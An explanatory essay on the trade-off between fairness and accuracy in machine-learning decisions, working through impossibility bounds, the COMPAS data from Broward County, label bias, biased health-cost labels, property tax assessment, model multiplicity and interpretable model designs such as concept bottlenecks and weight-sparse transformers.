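So far the conflict has been between kinds of fairness. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved that demographic parity also conflicts with accuracy. If a classifier satisfies it, the error rates of the two groups must add up to at least the difference between their base rates:

error rate in A + error rate in B ≥ |p_A − p_B|

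The proof starts with a lender that approves the same share r of groups A and B, where shares p_A and p_B would repay. Its decisions must be wrong for at least |r − p_A| of group A and at least |r − p_B| of group B. Whatever r is, these two minimums add up to at least the difference between p_A and p_B.

For the loan applicants, the minimum is 0.3. The earlier lender with equal approval rates and 85% accuracy reached this minimum, so no other way of achieving parity could have done better. Allowing a gap in approval rates lowers the minimum by the size of the gap.

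No training method can get below this minimum, whether it uses penalties, adversaries or separate thresholds. A bigger network or more data will not help either, as long as the recorded labels, which the bound treats as correct, stay the same. Overall accuracy may hide these errors. If B made up only 5% of applicants, a lender could approve exactly the right 50% of A and also approve 50% of B. Its overall error rate would be 1.5%, but it would be wrong about 30% of the people in B.

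### Equalised odds with imperfect predictions

A perfect predictor always satisfies equalised odds, so equalised odds has no such minimum. Its conflict with accuracy therefore depends on how good the predictions are, and nobody can predict repayment or crime perfectly.

Suppose the lender can sort the same 2,000 applicants only into those with a 60% chance of repaying and those with a 10% chance. Group A has 800 of the stronger applicants and 200 of the weaker ones, and group B has 200 and 800, so the base rates are still 50% and 20%. The lender is right most often if it approves everyone with a 60% chance and nobody with a 10% chance. The true positive rate is then 96% in A and 60% in B, and the false positive rate is 64% in A and 10% in B.

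The most accurate way to satisfy each fairness rule is as follows:

| Rule | Approved in A | Approved in B | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness rule | 800 | 200 | 75% |
| Equal true positive rates | 500 | 200 | 72% |
| Demographic parity | 200 | 200 | 69% |
| Equalised odds | 0 | 0 | 65% |

Equalised odds reduces accuracy the most, even though a perfect predictor could satisfy it without losing any. Approving more of the stronger applicants in A raises the true positive rate by three points for every two points it adds to the false positive rate, which means 15 more people who repay and 10 more who default. To match those increases in B, the lender has to approve 6 more who repay and 16 more who default. Across both groups, that adds 21 correct decisions and 26 wrong ones, so the lender is most accurate under this rule if it lends to no one. No one in B gets an extra loan under any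 of the three fairness rules, which critics call levelling down.

According to *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (2026), if the most accurate model has different error rates in different groups, and nobody can improve its accuracy for the worst-off group, the only way to equalise the error rates is to make the model less accurate for the better-off group. The paper stresses that real models often can be improved.

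Once a model has reached the frontier of the trade-off between fairness and performance, no method can make it fairer without reducing its performance. Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, considered every possible rule for yes-or-no decisions and a wide range of group fairness measures. They proved that the best trade-offs always come from applying group-specific thresholds to each person's probability of success. Where the frontier lies depends on the population, what the decision-maker values and the fairness measure, but not on whether engineers intervene before, during or after training. In one of their examples, a model behaved as if it applied a separate threshold to each group, although it had no access to group membership.

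Some of the optimal rules are unattractive. Under certain fairness measures, the decision-maker has to choose people whose chance of success is below a threshold over people in the same group who are above it.

### The measured cost in Broward County

Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated what fairness would have cost in public safety. They used ProPublica's records of 3,377 black and white defendants and trained a logistic regression, a much simpler model than a deep network, to predict who would be arrested for a violent crime within two years. They then assumed that the county would detain 30% of defendants, and found the thresholds that would prevent the most violent crime under each fairness rule. These are their averages over 100 random splits of the data, compared with a rule that considers only safety:

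| Fairness rule | Increase in violent crime by released defendants | Share of detainees whom the safety-only rule would release |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 9% | 17% |
| Equal false positive rates | 7% | 14% |
| Demographic parity among people with similar numbers of past convictions | 4% | 10% |

Ignoring fairness also has a drawback. The safety-only rule would detain 40% of black defendants and 18% of white ones. Among people who did not go on to commit a violent crime, it would detain 32% of the black defendants and 14% of the white ones.

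These estimates show that the conflict can be substantial with real data, but they assume a fixed number of detainees, so detaining one more low-risk person always means releasing someone riskier. A county that could detain fewer people, or supervise them in other ways, would have more options. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) disputes the assumption that a fairer tool must let more dangerous people go, and reports results consistent with research showing that fewer false positives need not mean more false negatives. The two findings are compatible because Corbett-Davies and colleagues compared the best rules for one set of risk estimates, and better estimates could reduce both kinds of error.

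### One threshold for everyone

Even a large loss of accuracy would not settle whether fairness or accuracy should give way. In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) make the moral argument that a decision-maker should estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and then apply the same threshold to everyone.

Suppose preventing a violent crime does b units of good and detaining a person does c units of harm. Detaining someone who would otherwise commit a violent crime with probability r has an expected value of rb − c, which is positive only if r is above c/b. If preventing a crime does four times as much good as a detention does harm, the threshold is 25%. This threshold doesn't depend on race. Using a different threshold for one group means either detaining people whose detention does more harm than good or releasing people whose detention would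 do more good than harm.

If the ideal detention threshold is 25%, equalising false positive rates in the Broward data would require thresholds of 17% for white defendants and 31% for black defendants. (The paper prints these two figures the other way round, but its conclusion requires this order.) The county would then detain white defendants with risks between 17% and 25%, which are too low to justify detention. It would also release black defendants with risks between 25% and 31%, and much of the resulting harm would fall on black communities because most victims of violent crime know their attacker. Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that both groups would therefore be worse off.

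They also deny that unequal error rates are good evidence of unfairness. A false positive rate depends on everyone above the threshold, including people far above it, whereas discrimination concerns where the threshold lies. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. The lender in the last example made the same decision for applicants with the same chance of repaying, but its false positive rates were 64% and 10% because A had more people with a 60% chance. Even if two groups have the same average risk, a single threshold will usually produce different error rates when one group has more people at high risk.

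In a simulation in the same paper, Corbett-Davies and Goel measured the chance that a model ranks a random reoffender as riskier than a random non-reoffender, where guessing would score 50%. Their model scored 76% for black defendants and 75% for white ones, so worse predictions could not explain the higher false positive rate for black defendants. They then deliberately made the predictions for black defendants worse. The false positive rates became equal only when their score had fallen to 57%, and by then the model would detain black defendants mostly through bad luck rather than because they were especially dangerous.

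Accurate estimates can also protect a group. COMPAS overstated women's risk of reoffending in Broward County, where women who scored 7 reoffended about as often as men who scored 5. A judge who used the same cut-off for both sexes would detain some women while releasing riskier men. Corbett-Davies and Goel therefore think a model should use a protected trait such as sex when it improves the estimate. For the same reason, they object to a bank that judges applicants by postcode alone and ignores their incomes, even if its scores are calibrated.

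The argument for a single threshold is strongest when the records are reliable and a decision has about the same social harms and benefits whoever it affects. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that neither condition is guaranteed. They note that arrest records may exaggerate the risk of heavily policed groups, and they recommend predicting violent crime partly because they consider records of it less distorted. They also accept that detaining a black defendant might do more social damage than detaining a white one, or that a diverse student body might benefit every student. In such cases, their own method of weighing harms and benefits could justify different thresholds.

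The deeper disagreement is over which people deserve the same treatment. Corbett-Davies and Goel say people with the same estimated risk, while ProPublica says people who go on to behave in the same way. Chouldechova analyzed what this difference could mean in a simple sentencing system with a short penalty for low scores and a long one for high scores. Among people who will not reoffend, the average racial gap in sentences in this system equals the extra penalty multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. If a high score added 12 months, then by ProPublica's figures, black defendants who never reoffend would get about 2.6 months more, on average, than their white counterparts. A single threshold can produce this gap even when it is the best policy overall.

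### How close to fair a classifier can get

The impossibility proofs rule out exact equality, which few organisations need. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) studied what happens when organisations tolerate small gaps between groups. They listed combinations of PPV, FPR and FNR for two groups, in steps of one percentage point, and counted those that obeyed Chouldechova's identity. They found 3,640 combinations with no tolerance, all with equal base rates, and 199,314 with a tolerance of 10 points on each measure. Even at 5 points, many combinations remained when base rates differed by less than 20 points.

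Broward County's base rates, 12 points apart, allow such a compromise on paper:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| PPV | 66% | 61% |
| False negative rate | 50% | 45% |
| False positive rate | 27% | 23% |

These figures satisfy the identity, and no gap exceeds 5 points. Achieving them would require a stricter standard for calling black defendants high-risk and slightly better predictions for white defendants than COMPAS made. It would also mean missing 50% of black reoffenders, compared with 28% under COMPAS. The compromise therefore still conflicts with the single-threshold view.

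Bell and colleagues also used a computer to search five real data sets, covering exam results, loans, diabetes and US census records, for selections of a given size that kept all three gaps small without lowering the PPV. They found such selections at every size for Taiwanese borrowers grouped by sex and for employment in New York grouped by race. They found none for a Ukrainian language exam, where the base rates of girls and boys were only 6 points apart, or for a German exam, where those of rural and urban students were 18 points apart. Fair selections are harder to find when base rates are small. They are also harder to find when people are grouped by race and sex together, because the largest difference between groups usually grows.

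This is good evidence that the impossibility theorems leave more room than many people assumed. It is weaker evidence that a trained network can use that room, because the computer chose the sets using the recorded outcomes. *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* (2025) presents a method that tries to keep up to five fairness gaps small at once while maximising accuracy. Like a lender or court, the method has to make its decisions before anyone knows who will repay or reoffend.

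## The view that the conflict comes from biased records and weak models

The proofs in the previous section assume that the recorded labels are correct, and estimates of how much accuracy is lost by making a model fairer usually assume that the original model already makes good use of its data. Some researchers argue that both assumptions often fail. If the records understate one group's successes, a fair model may look inaccurate only because it disagrees with wrong labels. And if a model is far from the best possible one, engineers may be able to make it both fairer and more accurate.

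### Errors in the records

In the loan example, the records show 500 positives among 1,000 people in group A and 200 among 1,000 in group B. Suppose that 500 people in each group would repay, but that the labels came from loan officers who marked past applicants as good or bad risks. The officers judged group A correctly but marked 300 of group B's 500 good risks as bad. Labeling error that falls more heavily on one group is called label bias.

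A perfect predictor of repayment would approve 500 people in each group. Its predictions would differ from the records for 300 of the 2,000 people, so its measured accuracy would be 85%. A network that copied the records perfectly would have a measured accuracy of 100%, but it would be correct for only 85% of people, because it would refuse 300 who would have repaid. The perfect predictor also satisfies demographic parity, while the copy has a gap of 30 percentage points. Replacing the copy with the perfect predictor would therefore achieve parity and raise true accuracy by 15 points, even though measured accuracy would fall by 15 points.

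Other ways of reaching parity do not bring this gain. The lender could refuse 300 good risks in A, or approve 300 people in B who are truly bad risks. Both policies also score 85% when measured against the records, with no gap in approval rates, but each is right about only 70% of people. A lender with only the records cannot distinguish these policies from the perfect predictor.

### When a fairness rule recovers the truth

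Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, worked out when a fairness rule would lead training to the right answer. They assumed that the labelling errors fall at random among B's good risks, so an applicant's features don't show whether the officer made a mistake. Suppose the features separate good risks from bad ones perfectly. A network still has to treat B's 500 good risks alike, although the records mark 200 of them as good and 300 as bad. If it is trained for accuracy alone, it will refuse them all, because that produces 200 errors on the records, while approving them all produces 300.

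Now suppose the lender requires equal true positive rates, measured on the records. If it refuses all the good risks in B, the rate for B is zero, so it would have to refuse all the good risks in A too, adding 500 errors. Approving the good risks in both groups produces fewer errors.

| Rule during training | Approved in A | Approved in B | Accuracy against the records | Accuracy against the truth |
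|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 0 | 90% | 75% |
| Equal true positive rates | 500 | 500 | 85% | 100% |
| Equalised odds | 688 | 500 | 76% | 91% |

Equalised odds does worse because it also uses the false positive rate, which the wrong labels distort. Approving B's 500 good risks means approving 300 of its 800 recorded negatives, a false positive rate of 37.5%. The lender then has to approve 37.5% of A's bad risks, about 188 people.

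Demographic parity gives the same result as equal true positive rates here, although Blum and Stangl describe it as inadequate under label bias. Demographic parity does fail when some of B's good risks are missing from the data, because the best classifier then approves a smaller share of the examples in B than in A.

Their main theorem allows for missing examples and imperfect features. Let r be B's share of the population and η the share of people whose true outcome differs from the best classifier's prediction. Let β₊ and β₋ be the shares of B's positive and negative examples that remain in the data, and ν the share of the remaining positives with a false negative label. Requiring equal true positive rates recovers the best classifier if

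(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₊(1 − 2ν) − ηβ₋] > 0

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₋ − ηβ₊(1 − 2ν)] > 0

The first condition ensures that approving nobody produces more errors on the biased data than the best classifier does, and the second ensures the same for approving everybody. In the example, r is 0.5, η is 0, both β values are 1 and ν is 0.6, so the left-hand sides are 0.4 and 1. The reliable data from A have to outweigh the misleading data from B, which is easier when B is small. If B makes up at most a third of the population and η is below a quarter, both conditions hold however severe the bias is.

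Engineers can also correct the data directly by giving some training examples more weight than others, as *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* (2019) proposes. In the example, counting each recorded positive in B four times gives B equal numbers of positives and negatives, as in A. A model trained in the ordinary way then approves all 500 good risks.

This can fail when two biases hide each other. Suppose a quarter of each group are good risks, so B has 200 good risks among its 800 people. If officers mislabel 100 of those 200 as bad risks, and 400 of the 600 actual bad risks are missing from the data, then 400 people remain and 100 of them have a positive label. That is still a quarter, so the groups show no difference to correct. Blum and Stangl show that requiring equal true positive rates can recover the best classifier even then, if A is large enough.

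The theorem assumes unlimited data, equal base rates and outcomes that are equally predictable in both groups. Sharma (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, extended the result to any data distribution, but only where the most accurate classifier is itself fair. The fairness rule therefore corrects the records only if it already holds in the real world. If only 20% of group B would really repay, the records would look the same, and a lender who approved 500 people in B would make 300 bad loans.

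### Testing fair models against better labels

The most direct test of this view is to train a model on biased labels and check it against unbiased ones. Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019) did this by simulation in *Unlocking Fairness*. In one experiment they took the COMPAS data from Broward County, treated the recorded reoffending as the truth and changed some labels to create bias. They also adjusted the test data to give both groups the same base rate.

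The fairer classifiers sometimes scored worse than ordinarily trained ones when tested against the biased labels. They scored better when tested against the original labels, and their lead grew as the bias increased. (The score was F1, which combines the true positive rate with the share of positive predictions that are correct.) When the researchers kept the original base rates, which differ by race, fairness lowered accuracy even against the original labels until the label bias was large enough for it to help.

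Their own method applied a fairness penalty to unlabelled examples, which is possible because demographic parity does not use labels. In another simulation, positive examples from the protected group were missing from the training data. Methods that enforced parity on those data overcompensated and became unfair to the other group, while the new method kept the two groups' selection rates almost equal. That result depended on an unlabelled sample that represented the population.

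The NeurIPS reviewers of *Unlocking Fairness* (2019) accepted the paper for its ideas but remained dissatisfied with its experiments. *ABCFair* (2024) adds stronger evidence from a data set on school performance that has both biased and unbiased labels. Fairer models were less accurate against the biased labels but more accurate against the unbiased ones. The methods with the best trade-off in the usual test did worse on the unbiased labels. Few data sets allow this comparison, because an organisation that had unbiased labels would normally train on them.

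### Predicting costs instead of illness

Sometimes every label is correct but measures the wrong thing. American health systems use commercial risk scores to decide which patients with complex needs get extra help. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one widely used algorithm in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, using records of 43,539 white and 6,079 Black patients at a large academic hospital. Patients with risk scores above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for the extra help. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8.

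The algorithm did not use race, and its scores were well calibrated for predicting medical spending in the following year. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But the health system spent $1,801 a year less on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty, distrust and doctors' biases reduce the care that Black patients receive. An accurate prediction of spending therefore understates how ill they are.

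To isolate the effect of the label, the researchers trained new models on the hospital's data, in the same way each time, to predict different outcomes. Among the 3% of patients with the highest scores, 14.1% were Black when the model predicted total costs and 26.7% when it predicted active chronic conditions. They also simulated a programme with room for 1.3% of patients:

| Patients chosen for | Share who are Black | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
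|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted cost | 17.2% | 10.0% | 4.7% |
| Worst predicted health | 29.2% | 6.7% | 7.6% |

The second model predicts illness more accurately and is fairer to Black patients, but a hospital that judged both models by how well they predict costs would conclude that fairness had reduced its accuracy. This argument applies equally to deep networks and simpler models, because a network that predicted costs more precisely would still underestimate Black patients' needs.

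The study's best-known figure comes from a different simulation, in which the researchers replaced healthier white patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of patients above the cutoff from 17.7% to 46.5%. The increase shows how large the disparity was, but the swaps used patients' actual illnesses, which a model would have to predict.

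Changing the label also requires deciding what the programme is for. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that predicting costs was a reasonable choice, since the programme is partly meant to reduce them. They add that other labels, such as avoidable costs or the number of active chronic conditions, could be justified as measures of who is likely to benefit.

### Weaker information about one group

Even with correct labels, the features may be less informative about one group than another. In *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2019) trace the conflict to this difference. In their example, half of each group is qualified, and exam scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. Qualified people average 4 in both groups, while unqualified people average 0 in the advantaged group and 1 in the disadvantaged group.

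The most accurate pass marks are 2 for the advantaged group and 2.5 for the disadvantaged group. At these marks, 2.3% of qualified people in the first group and 6.7% in the second wrongly fail. Lowering the disadvantaged group's mark to 2 makes these rates equal, but 15.9% of unqualified people in that group then pass, and its overall error rate rises from 6.7% to 9.1%.

More information reduces the accuracy lost to fairness. If the examiner adds a second, independent test on which qualified people in the disadvantaged group score 2 on average and unqualified people score 1, the error rate under the fair rule falls to 7.3%. Dutta and colleagues prove that a new feature separates qualified from unqualified people better exactly when it carries information about the label that the existing features lack. They suggest, for instance, that employers could interview more applicants before rejecting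 them.

They also prove that there is always some ideal population for which the fair rule is the most accurate. In the example, unqualified people in this population average 0 in both groups. The theorem gives the fair rule limited support, because many such populations exist and it does not show that any of them is closer to the truth than the given data.

### Better models of house prices

*Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* tests on a very large scale whether improving a weak model also makes it fairer. American counties tax homes in proportion to their assessed value. Most assessors have much less information than buyers do, so their estimates tend to be too close to the local average. This overvalues cheap homes and undervalues expensive ones, so owners of cheap homes pay tax at a higher rate, which economists call a regressive tax.

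The researchers used 26 million sales from 2018 to 2023, covering 95% of US counties. They measured accuracy by the average percentage error between assessed value and sale price, and fairness by three indices of regressivity. One of these, the price-related differential, is the average ratio of assessment to price divided by the ratio of total assessments to total prices. If a county assesses a $100,000 home at $120,000 and a $300,000 home at $270,000, the ratios are 1.2 and 0.9, which average 1.05, and the ratio of the totals is 0.975. The differential is therefore 1.08, and anything above 1.03 counts as regressive.

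Counties with more accurate assessments also tended to have fairer ones. To find out whether better information could improve both, the researchers ran two experiments:

| | More property features | Neighbourhood data from the Census |
|---|---|---|
| Type of model | Linear (LASSO) | Random forest |
| Starting point | Three property features | Current assessments |
| Counties tested | 2,059 | 1,619 |
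| Significant change in both accuracy and fairness | 908 | 238 |
| Both improved | 907 | 229 |
| One improved and the other worsened | 1 | 9 |

The paper's claim that the gains coincide more than 99% of the time is based on the first experiment, where they coincided in 907 of the 908 counties in which both measures changed significantly. In the other 1,151 counties, at least one measure did not change significantly. The second experiment is a better guide to policy because it starts from the assessments that counties actually use. The gains coincided 96% of the time in that experiment, but only about one county in seven showed a significant change in both measures.

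Gains in accuracy do not have to bring gains in fairness. Another of the three indices is the slope β of a line relating log(assessed value / sale price) to log(sale price). A negative slope means a regressive tax. For models 1 and 2, the researchers' proof implies

β₂ − β₁ = [(V₂ − V₁) + (m₁² − m₂²) + (MSE₁ − MSE₂)] / 2σ²

where V is the variance of a model's predicted log prices, m is its average error, MSE is its mean squared error and σ² is the variance of the actual log prices. If the average error stays the same, a more accurate model is also fairer unless its predictions become less spread out by more than the fall in squared error. Suppose σ² is 0.25 and the squared error falls from 0.10 to 0.08. If V rises by 0.02, the slope rises by 0.08 and the tax becomes fairer. If V falls by 0.03, the slope falls by 0.02 and the tax becomes more regressive.

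Extra features usually make predictions more spread out, because they help the model distinguish cheap homes from expensive ones. Appeals can make assessments less spread out. In Cook County, Illinois, owners of homes in the top fifth of sale prices appealed four times as often as owners of homes in the bottom fifth. Lowering assessments only for expensive homes that the county has overvalued makes assessments more accurate on average, but it also makes the tax more regressive.

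The two experiments show that many counties are well below the Pareto frontier. In a 2019 survey, only 16% of assessors' offices used automated valuation models. The researchers acknowledge that trade-offs may be more common where assessors already work close to the frontier. Their measure of fairness is also easier to reconcile with accuracy than demographic parity is, because predicting every price perfectly would make the tax perfectly proportional.

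The label may be biased even here. The researchers cite evidence that appraisers value homes in mostly Black neighbourhoods as much as 23% below comparable homes elsewhere. They argue that assessments closer to sale prices would still help owners in those neighbourhoods, whom counties have tended to overtax.

### Choosing whom to help

Public agencies face a different problem when they can help only a small number of people. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, studied four such cases:

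- mental health outreach to 500 people at risk of jail in Johnson County, Kansas
- safety inspections of rented housing in San Jose, California
- support for 10,000 students at risk of dropping out in El Salvador
- help for 1,000 American school projects at risk of missing their funding targets

They measured performance by the share of selected cases that were actually positive, and fairness by whether the true positive rate was the same across groups. Disparities initially ranged from 50% in the mental health programme to as much as 250% among the students. The researchers then set a separate threshold for each group while keeping the total number of selections fixed, and tested the thresholds on later data. Fairness improved substantially in all four settings, and the share of correct selections changed by no more than one percentage point.

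Rodolfa and colleagues suspect that a scarcity of places explains much of this result. When an agency can select only the people with the highest scores, those just below the cut-off are almost as likely to be positive as those just above it, so exchanging some of them reduces accuracy only slightly. An agency with more places might have to move its thresholds further. Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated much larger losses for Broward County, assuming that it would detain 30% of defendants, which fits this explanation. But the two studies also used different fairness rules, so scarcity may not be the main reason for the difference.

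These results show that making a model fairer can reduce its accuracy only negligibly in practice. They are weaker evidence about training deep networks for fairness, because the researchers used simpler models, such as random forests and logistic regressions, and adjusted thresholds after training instead of changing the training objective.

### Equally accurate models

Two models can have the same accuracy and make their mistakes on different people. Researchers call this model multiplicity. Return to the loan example and suppose that the records are correct, so that 500 people in A and 200 in B would repay. Each of these models makes 200 errors among 2,000 people:

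| | Approved in A | Approved in B | Accuracy | Gap in approval rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 500 who repay and 100 who default | 100 who repay | 90% | 50 points |
| Model 2 | 400 who repay | 200 who repay and 100 who default | 90% | 10 points |

A lender using Model 1 could switch to Model 2 and close most of the gap without losing accuracy. But Model 2 is on the Pareto frontier, so the lender could reduce the gap below 10 points only by accepting more errors.

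*The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that a company is unlikely to have the fairest of the equally accurate models if it has not looked for a fairer one. With some effort it can almost certainly find a fairer model, though finding the fairest is difficult. This matters in US law because a company may be liable if it could have met its needs with a less discriminatory model.

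In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) proved that finding a fairer classifier at a given level of performance is NP-hard, which means that no known method can solve every case efficiently. They also argue that this worst case is unlikely to stop companies from finding fairer models in practice. In their experiments, they generated alternative models at random and sometimes found one that reduced the disparity on new data without loss of performance.

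But random search may not be enough. In the mental health programme that Rodolfa and colleagues studied, every model they trained had a significant disparity until they adjusted its thresholds. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) addresses the further worry that a company could search forever because the next model might always be fairer.

It is also easy to find a model that only appears to be better. Laufer and colleagues give the example of a rule that approves exactly the people with positive labels in a lender's old data, then approves everyone who applies later. The rule has perfect accuracy on the old data and no gap in approval rates among the later applicants, but it would be useless to the lender. A neural network that has memorised its training data can mislead in the same way, so networks need to be compared on data that was not used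 to train or choose them.

Data collected after a model's release solve only part of this problem. They show how many people in each group the lender approved, but borrowers can take years to repay or default, and the lender may never learn whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

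## The view that transparency should come before accuracy

A model can score high accuracy by matching wrong labels or memorising data. Some researchers conclude that when a decision can do serious harm, people must be able to check how the model reached it, even if that means using a model that makes more mistakes. Researchers also disagree about how much accuracy is lost, and some of the strongest supporters of readable models think there is usually no loss.

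### Rudin's argument

The best-known statement of this view is *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018). It contrasts models that are interpretable by design, whose computation people can follow, with black boxes that someone explains afterwards. A black box is a model that is too complicated to follow or that its owner keeps secret.

Her objection to explaining black boxes is partly logical. A common kind of explanation is a second, simpler model that imitates the first. If the imitation were perfect, an organisation could use it instead of the original. An imperfect imitation misdescribes the original in some cases. For example, if it matches a risk score for 90% of defendants, it is wrong about the score for the other 10%, and a person reading the explanation cannot tell which defendants those are.

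Rudin's example of a better approach is a one-sentence rule for the Broward County defendants. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. She reports that this rule is about as accurate as COMPAS. A defendant can check the rule's prediction by hand and point out a mistake in the record.

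She makes the same claim about tabular data in general, where each column records something meaningful by itself, such as age, income or number of arrests. If engineers prepare the columns well, she argues, simple models often predict about as accurately as deep networks. The claim is weaker for photographs, sound and text, where a single pixel or letter means little until a network combines it with many others.

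*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) goes further and doubts that a high-stakes decision ever needs a black box. It points out that the field developed around low-stakes problems such as handwriting recognition and online advertising, and that most people never try to build an interpretable model. One example is from the 2018 California wildfires, when Google replaced the US government's air quality index with a company's secret model. Rudin recounts that this model rated the air as good while people were finding ash on their cars.

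Whether requiring readability reduces accuracy depends on which models exist. *Disciplining deliberation* (Fazelpour, 2024) distinguishes three sets of models. H contains all the models an engineer could train, H_A those whose loss is within a small margin of the best, and H_I those that people can follow. The best model in H_I can never beat the best in H, because H_I is part of H. But requiring readability pushes the loss beyond that small margin only if H_A and H_I have no model in common. Many different models can be equally accurate, as the previous section explained, so H_A may be large enough to include a readable one, though nobody can know without looking for it.

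### The case for proven performance

The philosopher Alex John London argued against this view in 2019, using examples from medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they still cannot fully explain why lithium stabilises mood. They had good reason to use both drugs because patients who took them got better. Many other treatments had convincing explanations but turned out to be useless or harmful. On London's view, a hospital should ask for a careful test of how often a network is right, and for which patients. If a readable model misses 12 tumours in 1,000 scans and an opaque one misses 8, choosing the readable model means missing four more tumours.

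High accuracy on held-back records doesn't prove that a model is safe to use. In the 1990s researchers trained several models on hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients would die. As Rich Caruana and colleagues recounted in 2015, one readable model had learned that asthma lowers the risk. Patients with asthma did die less often in the records, because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. A neural network was more accurate, but the team decided against using it because it might have learned the same pattern, along with others that nobody had spotted. The mistake would have improved a model's score on held-back records. A trial in which doctors followed the model's advice would have exposed it, but only by putting patients at risk.

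London's argument is therefore strong when an organisation can run a proper trial, as with a drug, and much weaker when it has only past records. Fazelpour adds that people usually want interpretability for safety, or so that a person can contest a decision, rather than for its own sake. A less accurate model may or may not provide either. He cites work suggesting that accuracy should come first in diagnosis, while transparency may deserve priority when a hospital has to ration scarce treatment.

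### Sparsity penalties

No loss function can measure directly whether people will understand a model, so engineers use stand-ins. The oldest is sparsity, the idea that a model with fewer working parts is easier to follow. A sparsity penalty charges for the size of every weight:

L(θ) + λ Σ_j |θ_j|

Counting the weights that differ from zero would be closer to the goal, but gradient descent cannot use a count.

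Suppose a model has three weights whose best values are 0.9, −0.3 and 0.05, and that moving a weight a distance d from its best value adds d²/2 to the loss. With λ = 0.1, the penalty moves each weight 0.1 closer to zero, or to exactly zero if it is already within 0.1, which gives 0.8, −0.2 and 0. The model no longer uses the third feature, so a reader has one fewer to consider. The other two weights have also moved away from their best values, and the three changes together raise the unpenalised loss by about 0.011.

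The linear models of house prices in the previous section used this penalty, which works well when the data have a few dozen columns. But in a network with a billion weights, removing nine in ten still leaves a hundred million.

### Concept bottlenecks

Another approach leaves most of the network alone and makes it pass its information through a layer that people can read. Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced this design, the concept bottleneck, in 2020. One part of the network turns the input x into scores ĉ for concepts that people have named, and a second part predicts the label from those scores alone. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe the two losses involved, one for the label and one for the concepts. Trained together, they give

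ℓ(ŷ, y) + λ Σ_k ℓ(ĉ_k, c_k)

where c_k is a human label for concept k.

A lender's network might read bank statements and score two concepts, steady income and heavy debt. The second part of the network then computes −1 + 3 × (steady income) − 2 × (heavy debt) and converts the total to a probability of repayment. An applicant who scores 0.4 for steady income and 0.6 for heavy debt gets a total of −1, or a probability of 27%. If a loan officer has seen payslips that prove the income is steady, the officer can change the 0.4 to 1, a correction that isn't possible in an ordinary network. The total becomes 0.8 and the probability 69%.

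Koh and colleagues tested the design on knee X-rays, with concepts such as bone spurs, and on photographs of birds, with concepts such as wing colour. Accuracy was close to that of ordinary networks, and it rose when people corrected wrong concept scores. The larger drawback is that somebody has to label every concept in the training examples. The scores can also mislead, because if λ is small, the network can learn to use a tiny difference between two scores, say 0.71 and 0.72, to pass on information unrelated to the concept's name.

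### Prototypes

Prototype networks explain a decision by comparison with past cases. Chaofan Chen, Rudin and colleagues published the best-known version in 2019. The network stores a few prototypes for each class, and each prototype is a patch of a real training photograph, such as the head of a particular bird. To classify a new picture, it measures how closely any patch resembles each prototype and adds up the results. The training loss is

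ℓ + λ₁ · (distance to the nearest prototype of the right class) − λ₂ · (distance to the nearest prototype of any other class)

The second term pulls at least one patch of every picture close to a prototype of the picture's own class, and the third keeps the picture's patches away from the prototypes of other classes. In tests on bird species, the networks lost at most 3.5 percentage points of accuracy compared with the same networks without prototypes. However, the distances are calculated from the network's internal numbers, so two patches with a small distance between them can look quite different to a person.

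### Transformers with almost no connections

Concept bottlenecks and prototypes make only the last stage of a network readable. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried to make the whole computation readable in transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. They put a hard limit on the number of nonzero weights instead of using a penalty. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each layer's tables and set the rest to zero. Training started with all the weights in use and gradually lowered the number, until only about one in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models.

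The models learned to continue Python code. To test whether they had become easier to follow, Gao and colleagues chose 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a piece of text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the network, or circuit, that could perform it with everything else frozen at its average value. The circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models with the same training loss. Deleting a circuit while leaving the rest intact badly damaged performance on its task.

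The quotation circuit has nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another has a positive value for double marks and a negative value for single ones. A later part of the network uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text.

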